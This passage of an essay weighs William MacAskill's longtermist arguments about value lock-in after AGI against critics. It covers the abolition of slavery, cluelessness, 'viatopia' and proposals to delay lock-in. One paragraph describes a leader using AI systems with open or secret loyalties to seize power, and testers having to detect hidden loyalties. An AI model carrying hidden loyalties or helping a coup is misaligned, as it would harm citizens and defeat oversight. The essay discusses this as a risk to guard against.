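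He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how spread out the possible outcomes are. If the future were equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, shifting the odds to 79–21 in either direction would reduce the variance by about a third. He thinks most of the reduction will come from things other than human extinction or AI takeover. The figure is his personal judgement and isn't derived from a model.

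MacAskill also argues that extinction would change the long-run future less than many longtermists believe. If humans died out, he thinks another species would probably rebuild civilisation, and he gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle our part of space if nobody on Earth did. Preventing extinction would then mostly change who lives here. Longtermists who want to prevent an AI takeover already assume they can tell a better civilisation from a worse one. This argument is a good reply to people who work only on survival because they think the effects of everything else fade over time. It has less force against Thorstad, who also doubts the astronomical value of preventing extinction.

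The weaker claim avoids several earlier objections. It doesn't require the great powers to agree, so Schliesser's complaint about world peace doesn't apply. It also doesn't require values that never change, so Hanson's examples of firms and cities don't refute it. A regime can even collapse and still have a lasting influence through whatever replaces it.

But a recurring risk of change can weaken path-dependence. Suppose the world always has one of two value systems, with a 1% chance each century of switching to the other. Starting with one system rather than the other makes it only 13 percentage points more likely to be in force after 10,000 years. After 100,000 years, the difference is about two in a billion. For early events to matter after a million years, some change must become almost impossible to reverse. Space settlement is a plausible candidate, because the first owners of a star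 system might be able to defend it indefinitely. If their descendants' values drifted, though, it would matter much less who had arrived first.

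## Could people today change which values last, and for the better?

Society may be open to change without people today being able to choose how it changes. Schliesser lists MacAskill's claim that people can shape society's future values as contentious, separately from the claim that society is malleable now. Even if AGI could keep values in force for a million years, people today have a reason to act only if they can predictably improve the values that last.

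MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, calls tractability the strongest argument against his own view. Tractability is how far effort now can predictably improve an outcome. He compares surviving this century with improving the future that follows if we do. Suppose the chance of survival is 80%, and the future we should then expect is 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing every risk to survival would add 20% × 10% = 2% of the best future's value. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 80% × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much. But nobody can solve either problem completely. If a grant could either remove a hundredth of the risk to survival or close a five-thousandth of the gap in quality, it would do more good if spent on survival.

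### The abolition of slavery

MacAskill's main historical evidence that people can change lasting values is the British campaign against slavery. Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the causes were economic, namely the declining profitability of the West Indian colonies and the spread of free-market ideas. Research in the 1970s refuted the claim about declining profitability. MacAskill adds that machines threatened only some of the work that enslaved people did. Many enslaved people were household servants, and in ancient Greece some worked in banking, skilled trades and the civil service. He concludes that slavery ended in large part because moral attitudes changed, and that those attitudes might not have changed.

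Much of the research behind this view came from the historian Christopher Brown, who told 80,000 Hours that moral progress is far from inevitable. But the historian Matthew Wyman-McCarthy points out in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that Brown and MacAskill emphasise different things. Brown stresses the contingency of the moment, when the American Revolution had made slavery a political issue and left Britons unsure how to run their empire, while MacAskill stresses the choices that activists made. The difference matters to anyone who wants to copy those activists, because activists can't bring about an event like the American Revolution. MacAskill keeps a picture of Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who saw slavery in Barbados in the 1720s and whose protests earned him ridicule. The mass movement against slavery began some sixty years later.

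Wyman-McCarthy thinks abolition is a natural model for longtermism because abolitionists had to make Britons care about people across an ocean, much as longtermists ask us to care about people in the future. But MacAskill is more interested in why the movement arose than in how it succeeded, and Wyman-McCarthy suggests that MacAskill could learn from its tactics. Abolitionism was a coalition of groups with their own purposes, including Evangelicals who wanted to make piety fashionable. An important difference between the causes is that enslaved people rebelled, and some who gained their freedom became campaigners, while future people can do neither.

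Abolition is limited evidence about which values could last a million years. MacAskill admits that it essentially happened once, in a single worldwide wave, so historians have no independent cases to compare. Britain passed its abolition act in 1833, less than two centuries ago. MacAskill's book also describes China's Qin dynasty, which was meant to last 10,000 generations but fell after 15 years.

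Plant doubts that slavery would have lasted forever without the early abolitionists. Even if they ended it 300 years early, he says, that would be a magnificent achievement but "disappointingly short-term" for MacAskill's purposes. But 300 years could be enough if lock-in is near. On Plant's figure, Britain would otherwise have kept slavery until about 2133. If AGI had then fixed British values in 2100, slavery might have lasted as long as the regime did. Abolition is fairly good evidence that activists can bring a moral change forward by generations, but AGI would have to make that change last for the rest of the million years.

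Abolitionists also had an advantage over people who try to influence the distant future, because they could see what slavery did to its victims, and this was reason enough to end it. Abolition's other effects were much harder to judge. Well into the twentieth century, Britons cited their opposition to slavery as proof that their empire did good, and nobody in 1833 could have known whether that would help or harm the world in the long run. Only distant effects could justify a campaign to improve values in the year one million, so cluelessness is a much greater problem for it.

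### Is harm easier than help?

MacAskill is optimistic about the future partly because people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. Even the worst atrocities have usually been a means to something else. He infers that the best possible future, which he calls eutopia, is much more likely than the worst. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept his claim about motives but reject his optimism.

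One of their objections is that the expected value of the future depends on more than the best and worst outcomes. Suppose the future has a 2% chance of being worth +100, a 1% chance of −100, a 37% chance of +10 and a 60% chance of −10. Its expected value is −1.3, even though the best outcome is twice as likely as the worst.

They expect bad futures to be common because it is easier to do harm than good. Anyone with a car could kill many people by driving into a crowd, but hardly anyone could save as many on an ordinary day. A body or an ecosystem works only while many parts work together, so damage to one part can ruin the whole. People have built weapons that could kill billions, and Persson and Savulescu say no instrument could do comparable good. Vaccines are a partial counterexample, though they take years of cooperation to develop and distribute. People also favour themselves and those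 close to them, so they often harm others as a side effect or by mistake.

Even when we are clueless about an action's remote effects, Persson and Savulescu would expect more of them to be bad than good, rather than treating the two as equally likely. That is a reason to distrust ambitious plans for the far future, including longtermist ones. It also makes it more valuable to stop others from doing irreversible damage, which is most of what MacAskill recommends. AGI might make good societies less fragile if it could do the constant repairs they need, but it would do the same for a tyranny, so the ease of doing harm matters most before lock-in.

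Persson and Savulescu agree that values could become locked in, but they doubt that longtermism would be among them. MacAskill concedes that an ideal about people we will never meet is a weak motive, and that he took a long time to accept the ideal himself. Persson and Savulescu conclude that humanity needs moral enhancement, including by biological means, to make people less partial.

The pessimism about motives is reasonable, but MacAskill's plan doesn't need everyone to become a longtermist. People can oppose a dictator for their own sake and their children's. Moral enhancement could create its own lock-in problem, because whoever decided which dispositions to strengthen would be choosing values for later generations.

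### Has anyone ever done this?

Plant complains more broadly that the book offers no convincing historical example of a change that was significant, persistent and contingent. In movements for the rights of women, gay people and animals, many people had the same ideas at around the same time. He thinks someone would probably have thought of animal liberation even if Peter Singer had not published a book about it in 1975. If earlier generations failed to shape the distant future, we should expect to fail too, unless something is different now. MacAskill answers that AGI is the difference, which Plant finds "worryingly like special pleading", since people always think their own time is special. MacAskill has himself argued elsewhere against the idea that we live at the hinge of history.

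Longtermists reply that the present differs from the past in several ways. Until Derek Parfit's work in the 1980s, hardly anyone treated the very distant future as a moral priority, but now a community of people tries to improve it. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases have given people the power to destroy civilisation for the first time. If this is not a pivotal time, longtermists can save money, do research and build a movement for a time that is.

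The existence of a community trying to improve the distant future is weak evidence that people today can do so. Its members will never learn whether they made life better in the year 10,000, so they can't correct their mistakes as malaria researchers can. New weapons show that people today could affect the distant future by causing human extinction, but that is little evidence that they could improve the values that last. Saving resources for later is sensible if AGI is centuries away, but it's a poor plan if values may lock in within decades.

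Still, "special pleading" is a little unfair, because MacAskill gives specific reasons to think that AGI differs from earlier technology, such as that it can be copied exactly, and critics can assess those reasons on their merits. Plant's argument does show that nobody has a track record of steering a lock-in, so nobody knows which kinds of intervention work.

MacAskill compares longtermism to an expedition into unknown territory, for which explorers can still pack useful supplies. Plant replies that we already have reason to want what these supplies represent, such as preparing for pandemics and preventing wars. If cluelessness limits longtermists to measures like these, it isn't obvious how much longtermism changes what we should do.

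### Keeping options open

MacAskill's main answer to cluelessness is that we can improve the future without knowing which values are best. On 80,000 Hours in 2025, he said he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and AI systems would look like, so he would aim for "viatopia", a state from which society could guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turned out to be. The long reflection is one form viatopia could take. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, similarly suggest building institutions that are "better at getting better" through experiment and learning. They think the case for such reforms is stronger over thousands of years than over millions.

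This approach replaces the question of which values are right with the question of who will choose them. Suppose today's preferred values have a 50% chance of being right, and people deciding a century later would have a 70% chance of choosing the right ones. Waiting is better only if the risk of something terrible locking in meanwhile is below about 29%, because 0.71 × 0.70 is roughly 0.50. If later people would be no wiser, waiting gains nothing. MacAskill must therefore believe that reflection tends to improve moral judgement, and that the people in charge later will want to reflect.

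Even then, people can disagree about which actions keep options open. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a world government that would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would make all later civilisation 5% worse by reducing diversity and locking in more authoritarian control. On those figures, creating the government would be a mistake, but it would be right if the government made civilisation only half a percent worse. Nobody today could measure a permanent loss of value that precisely.

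### Four ways to delay lock-in

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes some practical steps but warns that many of his ideas may be misguided or even harmful.

One aim is to prevent autocracy after AGI. A leader could use AI systems that were openly or secretly loyal to him to seize power without the help of soldiers and officials. MacAskill suggests requiring AI to obey the law and refuse to assist coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, and limiting even senior executives' access to it. For these measures to work, testers would have to detect hidden loyalties, and somebody would have to enforce the rules against very powerful people. Requiring AI to obey the law would also give little protection once a ruler controlled the legislature.

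This proposal has the clearest near-term benefits of the four, since people living now would be a dictator's first victims. Thorstad told the podcast Into AI Safety in October 2025 that he too had become more worried about authoritarianism, and cited the US government's pressure on universities. But he thinks attention to extreme or speculative risks sometimes draws concern away from present ones. Some of MacAskill's other suggestions are riskier. He would consider speeding up AI in democracies so that autocracies don't get ahead, and he admits such measures could contribute to an arms race.

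Restricting claims to resources in space is a stranger priority. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that captured much of it could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. MacAskill would like such restrictions, perhaps starting only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments would have to agree to them before anyone had a decisive lead, and the leader would have to keep its word even when breaking it had become enormously profitable. MacAskill thinks the world will probably not choose to wait. Clearer space law might prevent some disputes in the near term, but almost all of the expected benefit depends on rapid settlement of space.

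A more modest proposal is to make commitments explicitly temporary. New laws and institutions would expire after, say, 20 years unless people renewed them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. MacAskill's precedent is Intelsat, an international satellite network that countries set up under interim agreements. Talks on permanent terms began five years later, and the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Expiry dates would be useful now, because legislators often make mistakes. They would prevent lock-in only if those who gained power under an arrangement did not also control its renewal. Intelsat's members did not have to take power back from a government with an AGI army. Expiry dates can also end good protections, such as limits on surveillance.

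The most ambitious proposal is to slow the intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that might follow once AI can improve itself. Governments could require safety tests, limit the number of new chips or power stations, or develop AGI in a joint project. MacAskill thinks the leaders of both the United States and China would prefer a slower transition, but each would be tempted to race ahead while the other held back. An agreement could survive if each side could quickly detect the other's cheating. If AI were compressing a century of progress into a decade, a side that cheated undetected for three months would gain the equivalent of two and a half years of ordinary progress.

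He also considers letting one country or coalition build a large enough lead that it could be cautious without being overtaken. It would have to choose to slow down, and not to use its lead to dominate everyone else. Safety testing could prevent accidents in the near term, though slower progress would also delay new medicines. There will be much less rapid progress to slow down if Thorstad is right that no explosion is coming.

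### What $5,000 could do instead

Thorstad compares such work with other uses of the money. On *Into AI Safety*, he said that effective altruists had shifted hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, from causes such as saving lives for $5,000 each to AI safety. He said that people who want each extra dollar to do the most good have "a pretty high bar" for justifying this. He added that buying malaria nets for poor countries probably spreads wealth and power, whereas funding a research lab in California probably concentrates them. The podcast's host calculated that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, gave about $136 million to AI safety in 2024 and still gave just over twice as much to global health.

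The standard reply is that a small chance of a vast benefit can be worth more than a smaller benefit that is certain. If saving a life costs $5,000, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. Suppose that permanently improving the values an AGI preserves would be worth as much as saving a trillion lives. Then spending $1 billion on AGI would do more good in expectation if it raised the chance of that improvement by more than one in five million.

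But the money might also make the lasting values worse. If it had a ten-in-a-million chance of improving them and a five-in-a-million chance of doing equal damage, it would be worth five million lives in expectation. If the chance of damage were 9.9 in a million, it would be worth 100,000 lives, half as many as the malaria nets would save. Saving a child also has remote effects that nobody can foresee, but the child's survival is a large benefit we can be confident about.

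Thorstad doesn't rest his case on ignoring small probabilities. He told the podcast that he was unsure about fanaticism and that it is very hard to find a decision theory that avoids it. Longtermists can also accept that predictability matters. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, says the stakes are potentially far higher for the more numerous people of the distant future if we can help them "with equal ease and predictability".

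The two sides disagree about whether, and by how much, spending now is more likely to permanently improve the values that last than to worsen them. Thorstad's doubts about explosive AI progress lower both probabilities, and cluelessness makes it hard to say which is larger. Even if they are equal, work against AI-enabled coups has some value because it protects people alive today, though it must still compete with malaria nets for funding. A treaty about distant star systems would save nobody this century, so the case for funding it depends almost entirely on the difference between the two probabilities.
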